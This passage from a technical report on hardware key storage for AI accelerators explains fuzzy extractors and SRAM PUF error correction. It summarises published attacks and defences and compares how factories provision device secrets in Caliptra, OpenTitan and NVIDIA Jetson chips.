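where XOR gives 1 wherever two strings differ and 0 wherever they match. At a later start the chip gets a slightly different reading *x*′. It computes *w* XOR *x*′, which equals *c* except in the positions where cells have flipped. The decoder removes those errors and returns *c*. The chip then recovers *x* as *w* XOR *c* and hashes it to get the key. With one group of five cells it looks like this:

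| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Reference reading *x* | 01101 |
| Random codeword *c* | 11111 |
| Helper data *w* = *x* XOR *c* | 10010 |
| Later reading *x*′ (the third cell has flipped) | 01001 |
| *w* XOR *x*′ | 11011 |
| Nearest codeword | 11111 |
| Recovered *x* = *w* XOR *c* | 01101 |

Designers assume that anyone can read the helper data, *w*. Delvaux and colleagues explain that if *w* had to be secret, the chip would need protected permanent memory, and it could store the key there instead. So *w* can be kept in an ordinary flash chip on the board or on someone else's server, but it must not be lost, because the chip can't recover its key without it.

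Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2008), in *Fuzzy Extractors*, worked out what such a procedure can promise. A fuzzy extractor consists of one procedure that turns a reading *x* into a key *R* and public data *P*, and another that rebuilds *R* from *P* and a later reading *x*′. It comes with two guarantees:

- If *x*′ differs from *x* in at most *t* places, the second procedure returns exactly *R*.
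- If the readings have at least *m* bits of min-entropy, then *R* is almost uniformly random even to someone who has seen *P*. No test can tell *R* from a truly random string with an advantage of more than a chosen tiny number ε.

Min-entropy measures how hard the reading is to guess. If the most likely reading has probability *p*, the min-entropy is −log₂ *p*. Designers have to estimate it from measurements on sample chips. If the estimate is too high, the second guarantee fails with no visible sign, because the chip still produces the same key at every start. The definition also assumes that no attacker alters the helper data.

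The guarantee has a price in bits. Suppose the code has *n*-bit codewords and 2^*k* of them to choose from. The helper data is *n* bits long, but the random choice of codeword hides only *k* bits' worth, so publishing it can give away up to *n* − *k* bits about the reading. Dodis and colleagues show that the chip can then extract a key of

*m* − (*n* − *k*) − 2 log₂(1/ε) + 2 bits.

Some designs skip the hash and use the *k* bits that selected the codeword as the key. Dodis and colleagues warn that this is safe only if the reading was uniformly random, because otherwise the helper data leaks information about the key.

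### How many cells a key needs

Suppose each cell has a 10% chance of reading wrongly. This is well above the 3% on the Arduino boards, but a designer has to allow for temperature, long service and poor chips. A five-fold repetition code decodes a bit wrongly if three or more of the five cells flip:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

A 128-bit key is correct only if all 128 bits are. If each bit has a 0.9914 chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are is 0.9914 to the power of 128, or about 0.33, so the chip would get its key right at only one start in three. Even a 3% key failure rate would mean about one failure in 30 starts. Delvaux and colleagues give one failure in a million as a typical design target.

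Longer repetition can reach the target, but each bit would need 31 cells. Adding a second code takes fewer cells. The repetition code first reduces the error rate from 10% to under 1%, and then a code that is efficient at low error rates corrects the few wrong bits that remain. BCH codes, a widely used family, work well for this second step. One of them encodes 163 bits in a block of 255 and corrects up to 12 errors. If each of the 255 bits is the majority vote of five cells, about two will be wrong at a typical start, and very rarely more than 12.

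| Design, with 10% errors per cell | Cells | Chance that a start fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold repetition, 128 groups | 640 | 67% |
| 31-fold repetition, 128 groups | 3,968 | About 9 in 10 million |
| 5-fold repetition with a BCH code, 255 groups | 1,275 | About 4 in 10 million |

A PUF that supplied Caliptra's 256-bit obfuscation key in this way would need two such blocks, or 2,550 cells. A more cautious design for a 128-bit key allows for an error rate of 15%. It uses 15 blocks of a Golay code, which turns 12 bits into 24, and repeats each bit eight times, for a total of 2,880 cells, or 360 bytes. Accelerators have megabytes of SRAM, so the space for the cells is unlikely to deter anyone, although the decoder also takes up room.

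The cells have to supply secrecy as well as reliability. If the 1,275 cells are perfectly random, publishing the helper data leaves 163 bits of min-entropy. The proven method of extraction uses up another 158 bits when ε is 2⁻⁸⁰, a value that Dodis and colleagues suggest is small enough in practice, so the key has only 5 bits. Engineers avoid this loss by using an ordinary cryptographic hash and assuming that it behaves like an ideal random function, as *Efficient Fuzzy Extraction of PUF-Induced Secrets* (Delvaux, Gu and colleagues, 2016) describes. This assumption is common in cryptography, but the resulting key no longer has the proven method's unconditional guarantee.

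A failure rate of one in a million is also an average over chips. The 2015 overview by Delvaux and colleagues warns that the rate varies from chip to chip, while customers expect every part to be equally good. A chip that happens to have many evenly matched cells may fail far more often than another. Restarting would often cure a failure caused by noise, but it would help much less if ageing had permanently changed the preferred values of too many cells.

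### What the helper data gives away

In the five-cell example, the codeword was either all zeros or all ones, so anyone who sees the helper data 10010 knows that the reading was either 10010 or 01101. That reduces the possible readings from 32 to two, so the helper data reveals four of the five bits.

With perfectly random cells this does no harm, because one bit per group is still secret and the designer can use enough groups to make up the key. But if the cells are biased so that each has a 60% chance of reading 1, the min-entropy of a cell is −log₂ 0.6, or about 0.74 bits, and a group of five holds about 3.7 bits. Subtracting the four bits that the helper data may reveal gives a negative number, so the general bound no longer guarantees any secret bits, however many groups the chip has.

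Koeberl, Li and colleagues at Intel Labs called this the repetition code pitfall in *Entropy loss in PUF-based key generation schemes* (2014). Delvaux and colleagues replied that *n* − *k* is only an upper limit on the loss, and that biased cells lose less. They derived the exact figure for repetition codes. An attacker who knows that the reading is 10010 or 01101 should guess the one with more ones. That guess is right whenever at least three of the five cells read one, which happens with probability 0.683. So −log₂ 0.683, or about 0.55 bits, remain in each group.

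This means the principle still holds, but a design whose margins assumed unbiased cells may no longer keep enough bits secret. In the BCH design above, the 255 groups would hold 140 secret bits after the repetition code's leak, and the BCH code may leak up to 92 of those. The designer can then guarantee only 48 secret bits from the 1,275 cells, compared with 163 when the cells were unbiased. The Golay design starts with a margin of 52 bits. It can guarantee a full 128 bits, measured by average rather than worst-case guessing, only while between 41.8% and 58.2% of cells read one. The Arduino boards, at 62.7%, fall outside that range. Longer repetition makes the leak worse. With 31 cells to a group and 60% bias, only about 0.2 bits per group remain secret.

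Delvaux and colleagues later found tighter bounds for larger codes. For some codes, such as a Hamming code that spreads four bits over seven cells and corrects one error, the upper and lower bounds are equal and give an exact answer. If 70% of cells read one, the general bound guarantees 0.6 bits of secrecy per block for this code, but the true figure is 1.6. A designer who can prove the higher figure needs fewer than half as many blocks for the same key. The method also covers cells that tend to match their neighbours, a flaw that theoretical work often ignores because it complicates the mathematics. The general bound is already exact when the cells are unbiased and independent, because the loss is then exactly *n* − *k*.

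These calculations assume that the chip publishes its helper data once. If it repeatedly takes a fresh reading and publishes new helper data, an observer can learn which cells flip often. In a chip biased towards ones, a cell that never flips is more likely to be a one than a cell that flips often, so the error rates leak information about the values. In a 2016 paper, Delvaux and colleagues used this leak to refute the security claim of a published protocol in which the device sends new helper data at every authentication. A factory that enrols chip 17 again after each failed test, and logs the helper data each time, would leak some of the same information.

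### Removing the bias

A chip can also remove the bias before it computes any helper data. The oldest method, by John von Neumann, takes the cells in pairs. The chip discards each pair whose cells agree and keeps the first cell of each pair whose cells differ. If 60% of the cells are ones, the pairs 10 and 01 each have probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the kept bit is equally likely to be a one or a zero. The same is true for any other bias. The chip has to publish which pairs it kept so that it can pick the same cells next time, but this reveals only that the two cells in each kept pair differ, not which cell holds the one.

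The method wastes many cells. At 60% bias, it discards 52% of the pairs and one cell from each remaining pair, which leaves 24 bits for every 100 cells. The BCH design would therefore need about 5,300 cells instead of 1,275. An improved version halves the number of cells needed by keeping both cells of each differing pair and placing them in the same repetition group. The second cell is always the opposite of the first, which would normally be a serious leak, but here it reveals nothing new because the group's helper data already shows which of its cells agree. Another version goes through the discarded pairs a second time, comparing one pair with the next. This lets the Golay design handle cells that read one only 25% of the time, using about 4,900 cells.

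Debiasing slightly raises the error rate among the bits it keeps, because cells that go against the general bias tend to be less stable and debiasing keeps a larger share of them. Most versions of debiasing are also unsafe if a chip is enrolled twice. A cell that flips between the two enrolments changes which pairs the chip keeps, which moves bits from one group to another. Someone with both sets of helper data can then work out that certain groups hold the same bit.

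Delvaux and colleagues credit the basic scheme for PUFs to Van Herrewege's doctoral thesis and the improved ones to Maes and colleagues, whom they accuse of overlooking earlier work on the same problem. They agree that strongly biased cells need debiasing. But they think a plain code-offset design is competitive when 40% to 60% of cells read as 1, and their tighter bounds strengthen that case. They add that good modern PUFs have little bias, and that a large bias usually comes from an avoidable asymmetry in the circuit. Avoiding that asymmetry may be the best option for an accelerator maker, which can lay out its own cells, unlike the researchers with the Arduino boards, who had to use the existing memory.

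### Using the PUF to protect another key

Designers do not always use the PUF's output as the key. An RSA key, for instance, has to be built from prime numbers, so a string of random bits from silicon will not work. A maker may also want to choose the key, replace it, or move it to a new chip when the old one breaks. The 2015 overview by Delvaux and colleagues gives a simple solution, which is to derive a key from the PUF, use it to encrypt the application's key, and store the encrypted version in ordinary memory. Only that chip can decrypt the stored key, even if someone copies it.

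Caliptra allows something close to this when its obfuscation key *K* comes from a PUF. An attacker who has imaged the fuse seed *F* still needs *K*, which exists only while the chip is running, and preparing the chip for the microscope may well destroy the cells that produce it. The fuses also supply randomness, so a moderate bias in the PUF does less damage than if the PUF were the only source.

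A chip that stores its encrypted identity key in rewritable memory can recover the key, take a new reference reading as its cells age, and encrypt the same key again, which keeps its certificate valid. In Caliptra, *F* is burned in permanently, so the PUF must return the original *K* for as long as the accelerator is in service.

A PUF can also be used just to protect a key on its way to the chip. *Fuse attestation to secure the provisioning of secret keys* (Gotze, Iovino and Li, 2014), a patent assigned to Intel, describes a chip that derives a key from its PUF and sends it to a key server, encrypted under a class key. The chip then uses the PUF key to encrypt a report of how its configuration fuses are set. If the report shows a production chip rather than a prototype, the server encrypts a separate secret under the PUF key and sends it back, and the chip decrypts it and burns it into fuses.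 The patent does not show that Intel built this. The PUF key would hide the secret from the tester that relayed it, but the finished chip would hold the secret in its fuses, where a laboratory could look for it.

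## Attacks on keys derived from silicon variation

Calling a PUF "unclonable" can mean that nobody can manufacture a second circuit with the same output, that nobody can learn the output, or that nobody can make a different device behave like the original. A PUF can have one of these properties without the others.

Papers usually defend the claim about manufacturing. *Public-Key Based Authentication Architecture for IoT Devices Using PUF* (2020) makes a typical argument that an SRAM PUF resists cloning even by someone who has the layout files, because the layout does not show the small mismatches that determine each cell's power-up value. The factory can't control those mismatches either, so the claim is reasonable for silicon. It may not hold for other kinds of PUF. *Noise-limited secret key agreement with twin optical physically unclonable functions* (2026) studies pairs of optical PUFs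 with correlated outputs, which let two people derive the same key, and notes that a manufacturer could in principle make more than two.

An identity key derived from a chip's start-up values is secure only if those values stay secret. Even if nobody can manufacture a second chip with the same values, anyone who learns them can combine them with the public helper data and compute the key. A laptop with that key can then sign as well as the original chip can.

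*Physical and Mechatronic Security, Technologies and Future Trends for Vehicular Environment* (2018) divides the cloning of a PUF into characterization, in which the attacker learns how it responds, and emulation, in which the attacker reproduces the responses elsewhere. When the PUF produces a key, emulation just means copying bits into software, so the key is safe only if nobody can learn the PUF's output.

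### Reading and copying an SRAM PUF

Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) carried out both steps in hardware, using a trial PUF they built from a microcontroller's memory. According to *Physical and Mechatronic Security*, the microcontroller was an ATmega328P, and they read its memory by recording the faint light its transistors emit. They then used a focused ion beam to alter transistors in a second chip so that it gave the same response as the first. The second chip's memory still worked normally.

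An SRAM PUF can be physically cloned, at least on one small microcontroller. But an attacker who only wanted the key wouldn't need a clone, because reading the first chip is enough to get it.

A laser can read the memory faster. It heats a spot on the back of the silicon, which creates a tiny voltage and changes the chip's supply current by an amount that depends on the stored bit. In *Invasive PUF Analysis* (2013), Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues read about 4,000 bits of an ATmega328P in a single scan, and about 7,200 bits of a related microcontroller with features half the size, roughly 300 nanometres. *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions* (Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues, 2014), a later paper by the same group, shows a similar image of a 180-nanometre microcontroller. The outlines of its memory cells were too small to see, but the stored values were clear enough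 to recover the full response.

A laboratory can remove up to 99% of a chip's thickness without changing its PUF's response. PUF vendors had hoped that opening a chip would disturb its transistors and destroy the key, but in the 2014 paper, Helfmeier and colleagues complain that people generally assume this property and seldom test it. Makers also want a PUF to give the same output in heat and cold, and a PUF that is insensitive to its surroundings tends to be insensitive to tampering too.

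An alternative PUF measures a protective coating, so cutting through the coating changes the key. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025), which studies this approach, still relies on error correction and published helper data, as an SRAM PUF does.

*On the Effectiveness of the Remanence Decay Side-Channel to Clone Memory-based PUFs* (2013) describes an attack that doesn't require imaging the chip. It relies on memory keeping its contents for a moment after the power goes off. After a very short interruption, some cells still hold old data and others have taken their start-up values. By comparing the results of slightly different interruptions, an attacker can work out the PUF's output a little at a time. The attack worked on two SRAM PUFs in 65-nanometre test chips. It depends on the PUF using memory that the device also uses for other purposes, and this sharing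 is what makes SRAM PUFs cheap. An accelerator maker could avoid the problem by giving the PUF a separate block of cells that ordinary software can't write to.

An SRAM PUF's start-up values stay in its cells until something overwrites them, so wiping the key derived from them is not enough. Storing the opposite value in each cell, which should slow ageing, leaves an inverted copy that a laser could read just as easily. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) notes that some encryption circuits leave the key itself in their registers for as long as the device has power.

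Laser readout requires a chip to be powered but not switching, so chips can carry sensors that erase their secrets if the clock stops or the supply voltage changes. In *Chypnosis* (2025), Mitard, Monfared and colleagues got past such sensors on two AMD FPGAs, which are reconfigurable chips. They dropped the supply voltage so quickly that the transistors stopped switching before the sensors could respond. This also stopped the clock without the researchers touching its source, and the registers kept their data. The team then recovered secret bits in a single measurement, using a laser on one FPGA and radio-frequency signals sent through the power supply on the other.

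This experiment weakens an argument for using a PUF, although it did not involve one. The argument, described in *When the Decoder Has to Look Twice* (Ruchti, Gruber and Pehl, 2022), is that a PUF's secret exists only while the chip is using it, so tamper sensors can concentrate on protecting that short period. The secret's short life helps much less if a sudden voltage drop can freeze the chip during that period and disable the sensors. The attacker still has to control the chip's core supply and stop the chip at the right moment. Mitard and colleagues discuss possible countermeasures, but these often require changes outside the chip or don't work with existing hardware.

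The two FPGAs used a 28-nanometre process. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) predicts that laser probing will be difficult on logic made in the newest processes, because light cannot resolve details far below its own wavelength. This limit probably helps protect accelerators. It doesn't apply in the same way to the radio-frequency method, which forms no image.

### Learning secret bits by changing the helper data

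An attacker can also use the chip itself to test guesses about its PUF. He changes the helper data, restarts the chip and checks whether it still recovers its key. He can detect a failure without seeing the key, because the chip either doesn't boot or produces a signature that doesn't match its certificate.

For example, suppose a chip has six cells in two groups of three, and each group stores one key bit as the codeword 000 or 111. The helper data lists which cells to read and contains the XOR of each group's reading with its codeword. The key is the two encoded bits.

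| | Group A (cells 1 to 3) | Group B (cells 4 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 011 | 101 |
| Codeword | 111 | 000 |
| XOR of the two (public) | 100 | 101 |
| Key bit (secret) | 1 | 0 |

An outsider can tell from the public values that group A reads either 100 or 011, and that group B reads either 101 or 010. All four keys are still possible.

The attacker wants to know whether cells 1 and 4 hold the same value. He first flips one bit of group B's helper data. The majority vote corrects this error, so the chip still works, but group B can't tolerate a second error. Then he edits the list so that the chip reads cell 1 instead of cell 4.

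| Change to group B | Reading | Helper data | Decoder receives | Decoded bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 101 | 101 | 000 | 0 (correct) |
| One helper bit flipped | 101 | 100 | 001 | 0 (correct) |
| Same, with cell 1 in place of cell 4 | 001 | 100 | 101 | 1 (key fails) |

The chip failed to recover its key after the swap, so the swapped cells must differ, because swapping equal cells would have changed nothing. Either group A reads 100 and group B reads 010, or group A reads 011 and group B reads 101, so the key is either 01 or 10.

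With 128 groups, the attacker could compare group A with each of the others. These 127 comparisons would leave only two candidates for a 128-bit key. With noisy cells, he would have to repeat each test several times. If the chip did not allow a cell to be read twice, he could compare both cells with an unused one instead. Delvaux and colleagues describe this weakness in schemes that store a list of selected cells, and find that it can expose the entire response except for whether all the bits should be flipped.

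Recent designs still combine cell selection with error correction. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* selects very stable cells so that a code correcting a single error is enough. One altered bit would use up the one error the code can correct. The attack's success would depend on whether an attacker can edit the list of selected cells.

An attacker who can change only the XOR values learns much less. Nearly all PUF designs use linear codes, in which the XOR of any two codewords is another codeword. Replacing one codeword's pattern with another's in the helper data then has the same effect whatever the secret is, so the result reveals nothing. In a nonlinear code the effect can depend on the secret codeword, and Delvaux and colleagues give a procedure that finds the codeword by elimination. Even with a linear code, an attacker can estimate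 a cell's error rate by flipping the corresponding bit and measuring how much more often the chip fails, but this takes many measurements.

Other key generators have proved weaker. *Key-recovery Attacks on Various RO PUF Constructions via Helper Data Manipulation* (Delvaux and Verbauwhede, 2013) covers several published designs based on ring oscillators, small loops of gates whose speeds vary from chip to chip. It shows that altering the helper data could reveal part or all of the key. *Attacking PUF-Based Pattern Matching Key Generators* (Delvaux and Verbauwhede, 2013) shows how to break a scheme that publishes a short piece of a long PUF output and uses the piece's position as the secret. It demonstrates the attack on a 65-nanometre PUF and proposes a countermeasure.

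### Protecting the helper data

The chip has to detect changes to the helper data, because hiding the data isn't enough if an attacker can still write to it. The attacker can set a bit to zero without knowing its original value. Delvaux and colleagues point out that if the chip still works, the bit was already zero.

In 2005 Boyen and colleagues introduced robust fuzzy extractors, with a proof of security against an attacker who alters the helper data. Becker (2017), in *Robust Fuzzy Extractors and Helper Data Manipulation Attacks Revisited*, found that the original construction can't correct enough errors for practical PUFs. The proof needs a strict limit on how many errors the decoder will correct, and designs that cope with real PUF noise lack a useful limit.

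The 1,275-cell design from the discussion of error correction shows the gap. It combines five-fold repetition with a BCH code that corrects up to 12 wrong groups. Three errors in each of 13 groups would defeat it, so it is guaranteed to correct only 38 errors. At a 10% error rate, about 128 cells are wrong at each start. The design still nearly always succeeds because the errors are spread out.

Engineers therefore use simpler checks without the full proof. Delvaux and colleagues compare four:

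| Check | What it achieves | Weakness or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Store a hash of the key | Detects a wrong key | The attacker can still see when recovery fails |
| Store a hash of the key and helper data together | Rejects any altered helper data, even if the key comes out right | The decoder has already processed the altered data, which can help someone measuring the chip |
| Sign the helper data at the factory | Lets the chip reject altered data before using it | Needs signature-checking hardware and a public key that nobody can replace |
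| Mix the helper data into the key | Makes altered data produce a different key | Detects nothing, and gives weak protection if the attacker can see output made with the wrong key |

Hashing the key and helper data together stops the six-cell attack because any change to the helper data makes the chip fail, whether or not the two cells match. But Becker also found new attacks on constructions that resemble a robust fuzzy extractor but lack its strict limit on errors. Ruchti and colleagues, describing Becker's earlier work, mention that with certain codes an attacker can force the chip to produce a key he has chosen. Since he knows that key, he can compute a matching hash himself.

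Another approach, the reverse fuzzy extractor, moves the decoder off the chip. The chip sends fresh helper data to a server, which corrects the errors. *Lightweight (Reverse) Fuzzy Extractor with Multiple Referenced PUF Responses* (2018) argues that the server would notice an unusual number of failures. *SecuCode* (2018), a scheme for updating the firmware of battery-free radio tags, relies on the same point and adds that these attacks need many attempts. The approach suits a tag that talks to its owner's server better than it suits an accelerator, which should be able to recover its identity key on its own at every start.

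Locked fuses look like the simplest defense for an accelerator. The factory could burn a 256-bit hash of the helper data into them, and the chip could check the helper data before reading any cells. The hash would have to be permanent but not secret. Delvaux and colleagues see a requirement like this as giving up part of a PUF's advantage, but an accelerator built around Caliptra has fuses anyway. The remaining drawback is that a chip taking a new reference reading as it ages would need another set of fuses for the new hash.

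### Faults in the error correction

The decoder that processes helper data also handles the secret, even when no one has tampered with the data. According to *Early RTL Analysis for SCA Vulnerability in Fuzzy Extractors* (2020), most known attacks on fuzzy extractors target the decoding stage.

Ruchti and colleagues attacked a decoder on 15 FPGA boards, with 100 random keys on each. The decoder received a 127-bit codeword one bit at a time. As in the six-cell example, the researchers first changed the helper data to use up the decoder's margin for error, so that one more wrong bit would produce a wrong key. They then added a mistimed clock pulse, which made the decoder read one bit twice and skip the next. If the key still came out right, the two bits were probably equal.

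After 250 passes, the attack got about 15 of the 127 bits wrong on average. The errors clustered at certain positions, so someone who knew those positions would have had to guess about nine bits on average and never more than 19, which gives at most about half a million candidates. Adding artificial PUF noise of up to 15% made little difference.

They also tested a standard defence against power measurements, which mixes a random codeword into the decoder's input and removes its effect later. When the chip added this mask just before the BCH decoder, the attack got easier, and the team recovered all 1,500 codewords without an error. The secret bits reached the decoder slightly later than the mask bits, so a well-timed pulse disturbed only the secret bits. Masking the data before both decoding steps worked much better. On average, 47 of the 127 bits were then wrong, not far from the 63.5 that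 guessing would give. But the boards varied a lot, and on the weakest one an attacker would have had only about 19 bits of the 64-bit key left to guess.

Another version of the attack used timings found on other boards and left the helper data unchanged, so checking that data cannot stop it. It worked because the extra pulse often disrupted this decoder even when it could have corrected more errors. The researchers could control the pulse's timing very precisely because they generated it inside the FPGA, whereas an accelerator's owner would have to disturb a finished chip from outside. A decoder that handles many bits at once would also be harder to attack.

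### Why machine learning rarely threatens a PUF key

Many of the best-known attacks on PUFs use machine learning to predict answers to new challenges. They mainly affect PUFs that compare delays. In an arbiter PUF, for example, two copies of a signal race through perhaps 128 stages. Each bit of the challenge decides whether the signals swap paths in one stage, and the output shows which signal arrives first. The time difference between them is

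*D* = *a*₁*s*₁ + *a*₂*s*₂ + … + *a*₁₂₉*s*₁₂₉

where each *s* is +1 or −1 and follows from the challenge, and each *a* is a fixed delay difference in the chip. The output is one if *D* is positive and zero otherwise. These 129 numbers therefore determine the answers to all 2¹²⁸ challenges. Every answer the attacker sees tells him the sign of one such sum, and after enough answers a program can estimate the numbers well enough to predict the rest. This breaks the claim that no other device can behave like the original, even though nobody has built a second circuit.

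Modelling attacks don't carry over to an SRAM PUF, because each cell's start-up value is largely independent of its neighbours'. An attacker who learns the values of a thousand cells can infer very little about the next one. A chip that derives a key from the PUF also doesn't reveal the PUF's output. Outsiders see only signatures, which they can't use to train a model.

The exceptions include keys generated by giving a delay PUF many challenges, since the helper data then reveals something about the answers. The pattern-matching scheme that Delvaux and Verbauwhede broke could work this way, and their test chip combined four arbiter PUFs. Ruchti and colleagues consider such attacks no serious threat to most key storage, because most key-storage schemes use PUFs with only one challenge.

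### PUFs and fuses under attack

| | Seed in fuses, protected by a class key | Key from an SRAM PUF |
|---|---|---|
| Chip switched off | The seed is in the fuse array, where a laboratory can image it at leisure. The attacker also needs the class key. | The cells hold no values. The attacker finds only helper data, which he may be able to change. |
| Chip running | The seed and key pass through registers, and faults at power-up may defeat the locks. | The start-up values sit in memory until something overwrites them. The key passes through registers, and the decoder is one more target. |
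| One successful extraction | The attacker gets one chip's identity. If he also has the class key, he can use it on any other seed from that design. | The attacker gets one chip's identity. He has to measure every other chip separately. |

A PUF protects a chip best when the attacker cannot switch it on. That is rare, because someone who steals an accelerator can usually power it up. Ruchti and colleagues also note that sensors that work only while the chip is running do not stop an attacker from modifying the hardware before the chip is powered on.

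*Feasibly clonable functions* (2013) concluded that SRAM PUFs only marginally improve on conventional key storage. Later evidence is mixed. Zonenberg and colleagues made imaging antifuses far cheaper, which strengthens the case for keeping nothing readable in an unpowered chip, but *Chypnosis* makes it harder to rely on sensors once the chip is running. None of these experiments used an accelerator, so it remains uncertain how much SRAM PUFs would improve on conventional key storage in one.

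If Caliptra's obfuscation key comes from a PUF, an attacker has to extract that key and also read the fuses. He would probably attack the PUF first, since exposing the fuses could wreck the chip. He would have to repeat both extractions on a second chip, though he could reuse his equipment and much of what he had learned about the design.

Recovering from a successful attack is difficult whether the key is stored in fuses or derived from a PUF. Burned fuses cannot be restored. A chip with a PUF can choose a new codeword and publish new helper data, but an attacker who knows the PUF reading can XOR it with the new helper data to obtain the new codeword. The chip would therefore need to use a different set of cells.

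## Secrets made inside the chip and secrets supplied from outside

Extracting a device secret from a finished chip takes a laboratory, but someone who copied the secret in the factory can compute the identity key on a laptop before the accelerator reaches its first owner. Fuse shielding and tamper sensors won't stop them. So a buyer's main question about any method of giving a chip its secret is whether the secret ever existed outside the chip.

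The type of memory doesn't determine whether a secret was made inside the chip or supplied from outside. Fuses can hold a number that the chip made or one that a server sent. A PUF can also protect a key that came from elsewhere, as it does in the microcontroller that Microchip's *Key Management* describes. The maker can discard the original keys once the chip has its protected copies, but the buyer has to trust that it did. A key made inside the chip can also leave it. Gotze, Iovino and Li (2017), in *Secure provisioning of secret keys during integrated circuit manufacturing*, describe a scheme much like the one in their 2014 patent, in which the chip sends out its PUF key encrypted under an embedded key, so anyone who holds the embedded key can read the PUF key.

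### Who could see the secret, and who could choose it

CHIPS Alliance lists three sources for Caliptra's seed: the chip's own random number generator, an outside machine such as an HSM, or a combination of the two. If the chip makes the seed, the tester never handles it. The tester sets a request bit in a register and powers up the chip. The start-up code reads the bit, checks again that the chip is in its manufacturing state, and reads 512 bits from the generator. It sends them to the fuse controller, at an address the chip's designers chose, and sets another bit to report that it has finished. The tester then starts the fuse burn. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025), only Caliptra's own core can program that part of the fuse memory.

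OpenTitan's self-generated flow similarly keeps the secrets inside the chip. The chip makes all its device secrets from its own source of randomness, writes them into fuses and flash memory, and sets the locks. It sends out only its public key, and a server on the factory floor returns a certificate.

Nobody is known to be able to choose a PUF's secret, since the factory can't control the mismatches that determine it, but someone may still see it. If the tester reads the raw cells to pick out the stable ones, the factory has a copy of the reading. A chip can avoid this by selecting the stable cells itself. Microchip's *Key Generation* describes a microcontroller that can send keys derived from its PUF straight to a security module, without exposing them to the processor or a debugger. Axiado, which makes security chips, says it supplies a PUF's output to Caliptra so that no outside party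 knows the device secret.

An injected secret starts in an HSM and may then pass through a server, a local network, the tester and the chip's contacts. Whoever controls the HSM can choose every secret it sends. CHIPS Alliance tells vendors to ask whether the injection equipment can also use Caliptra's obfuscation key, because the seed alone doesn't reveal the device secret. In Caliptra's "passive" mode, which is for chips that manage their own fuses, the factory programs the seed by whatever method the chip's maker chose.

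| Origin of the secret | Who could see it in the factory | Who could choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Random number made on the chip and burned into fuses | Anyone who can read the chip's internals while it makes or burns the number | Nobody, if the generator is sound |
| PUF reading | The tester, if it reads the raw cells | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Injection from an HSM | The HSM's operators, and any machine that handles the secret unencrypted | Whoever controls the HSM |
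| Mix of inside and outside randomness | Anyone who sees both inputs, or the result | Someone who sees one input before supplying the other |

For Caliptra, the entries in the "see" column describe the seed rather than the device secret.

### Delivering a secret to a blank chip

Factories often can't encrypt a secret on its way into a new chip because the chip has no key yet, as Richardson (2026) points out in a draft survey of how manufacturers install keys. Richardson thinks sending the secret unencrypted may be acceptable over a private wired network, which can often be as secure as a direct connection through test probes.

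OpenTitan's injected flow avoids this problem by having the chip make a temporary key pair. The chip sends out its identifier and the public key, and the server checks that the message came from a genuine chip. An HSM-backed server then generates the device secrets and encrypts them and the certificate so that only the holder of the temporary private key can read them. The tester relays the encrypted package in one-kilobyte pieces. Before accepting it, the chip compares the sender's public key with a list in its signed personalization software. It then decrypts the secrets and stores them in fuses and flash.

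This protects the secrets from the tester but not from the server, which made them. It also relies on the chip's random number generator, even though the secrets come from outside. If the generator is weak, someone who recorded the exchange can guess the temporary private key and decrypt the secrets.

NVIDIA's Jetson modules, small computers for robots and similar machines, use keys already in the chip. NVIDIA's *Factory Secure Key and Expansion Key Provisioning* describes an array of 64 secret 256-bit keys in the chip's internal read-only memory. NVIDIA can assign 46 of them to companies that build Jetson into their products. A company uses its assigned key to encrypt and sign its fuse data in a secure place, then sends the file to the factory. The chip decrypts the data and burns it into the fuses, so the factory staff never see it unencrypted.

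NVIDIA's customers needed more than 46 keys, so the company now derives more from key 62 of the 64. A customer creates an RSA key pair and sends NVIDIA the public key, and NVIDIA uses it to encrypt the derived keys before sending them back.

The scheme depends on keys that are the same in many devices. A laboratory that read a customer's key out of one module could decrypt that customer's files for the others. Reading key 62 would be worse, because an attacker who also had the derivation details could compute the keys of every customer who relies on it. NVIDIA generated the keys, so it can presumably decrypt the files too. The scheme therefore protects customers from a dishonest factory, but they still have to trust NVIDIA and the chip's read-only memory. It is designed to deliver customers' own boot and encryption keys, and does not show how NVIDIA gives its data-centre GPUs their identity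 keys.

Another arrangement deliberately keeps a copy of the secret outside the chip. A chip supplier puts a random seed in each chip and gives the same seeds to the company that builds the finished device. The chip and the company each compute the same key pair from the seed, so the company can certify the public key without having the chip. Richardson considers the delivery of the seeds, often in batches by courier, the weakest point in such schemes, and says the company can destroy the seeds as soon as it has made the certificates. Duval (2021), in *Onboarding software on secure devices to generate device identities*, patented a version in which a server keeps a copy of the factory secret and uses it to compute the device's public keys. The server keeps the copy because it needs the secret again when the device's software changes.

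### Why a maker might still inject secrets

Injection has advantages on a production line. The factory can generate random numbers on a machine that it has tested thoroughly, instead of relying on a new generator in every chip. It also knows the public keys before the chips exist, so it can order certificates in advance and write the key and certificate in one step. If the link to the certificate authority goes down for an hour, the line can keep running. According to Richardson, production managers worry that the line will have to wait for each certificate if keys are made on the chip.

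A two-second wait on each of a million chips adds up to about 23 days of tester time. That matters to makers of very cheap chips, but probably much less for an accelerator, which sells for thousands of dollars and is likely to spend far longer on the tester anyway.

The production line may not have to wait for the certificate authority, even when a request takes hours. Chowdhury, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), who work at Intel, describe a factory flow in which the tester reads each chip's public key at wafer sort and sends it off in a signed file. A separate facility obtains the certificates and returns them in time for a later test, when the factory writes them into the chips.

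Chowdhury and colleagues describe a flow that accepts keys from a PUF, an on-chip generator, or Intel's key generation facility, which makes them in advance. They call PUFs one of the most effective options. They also say that PUF keys can't be extracted, but the attacks on SRAM PUFs make this hard to accept as a general rule. They describe keys made in advance as cost-effective and more flexible for customers. They stress that the facility issuing the certificates handles no manufacturing secrets. That is true, but if a customer chooses keys made in advance, the key generation facility has handled every private key.

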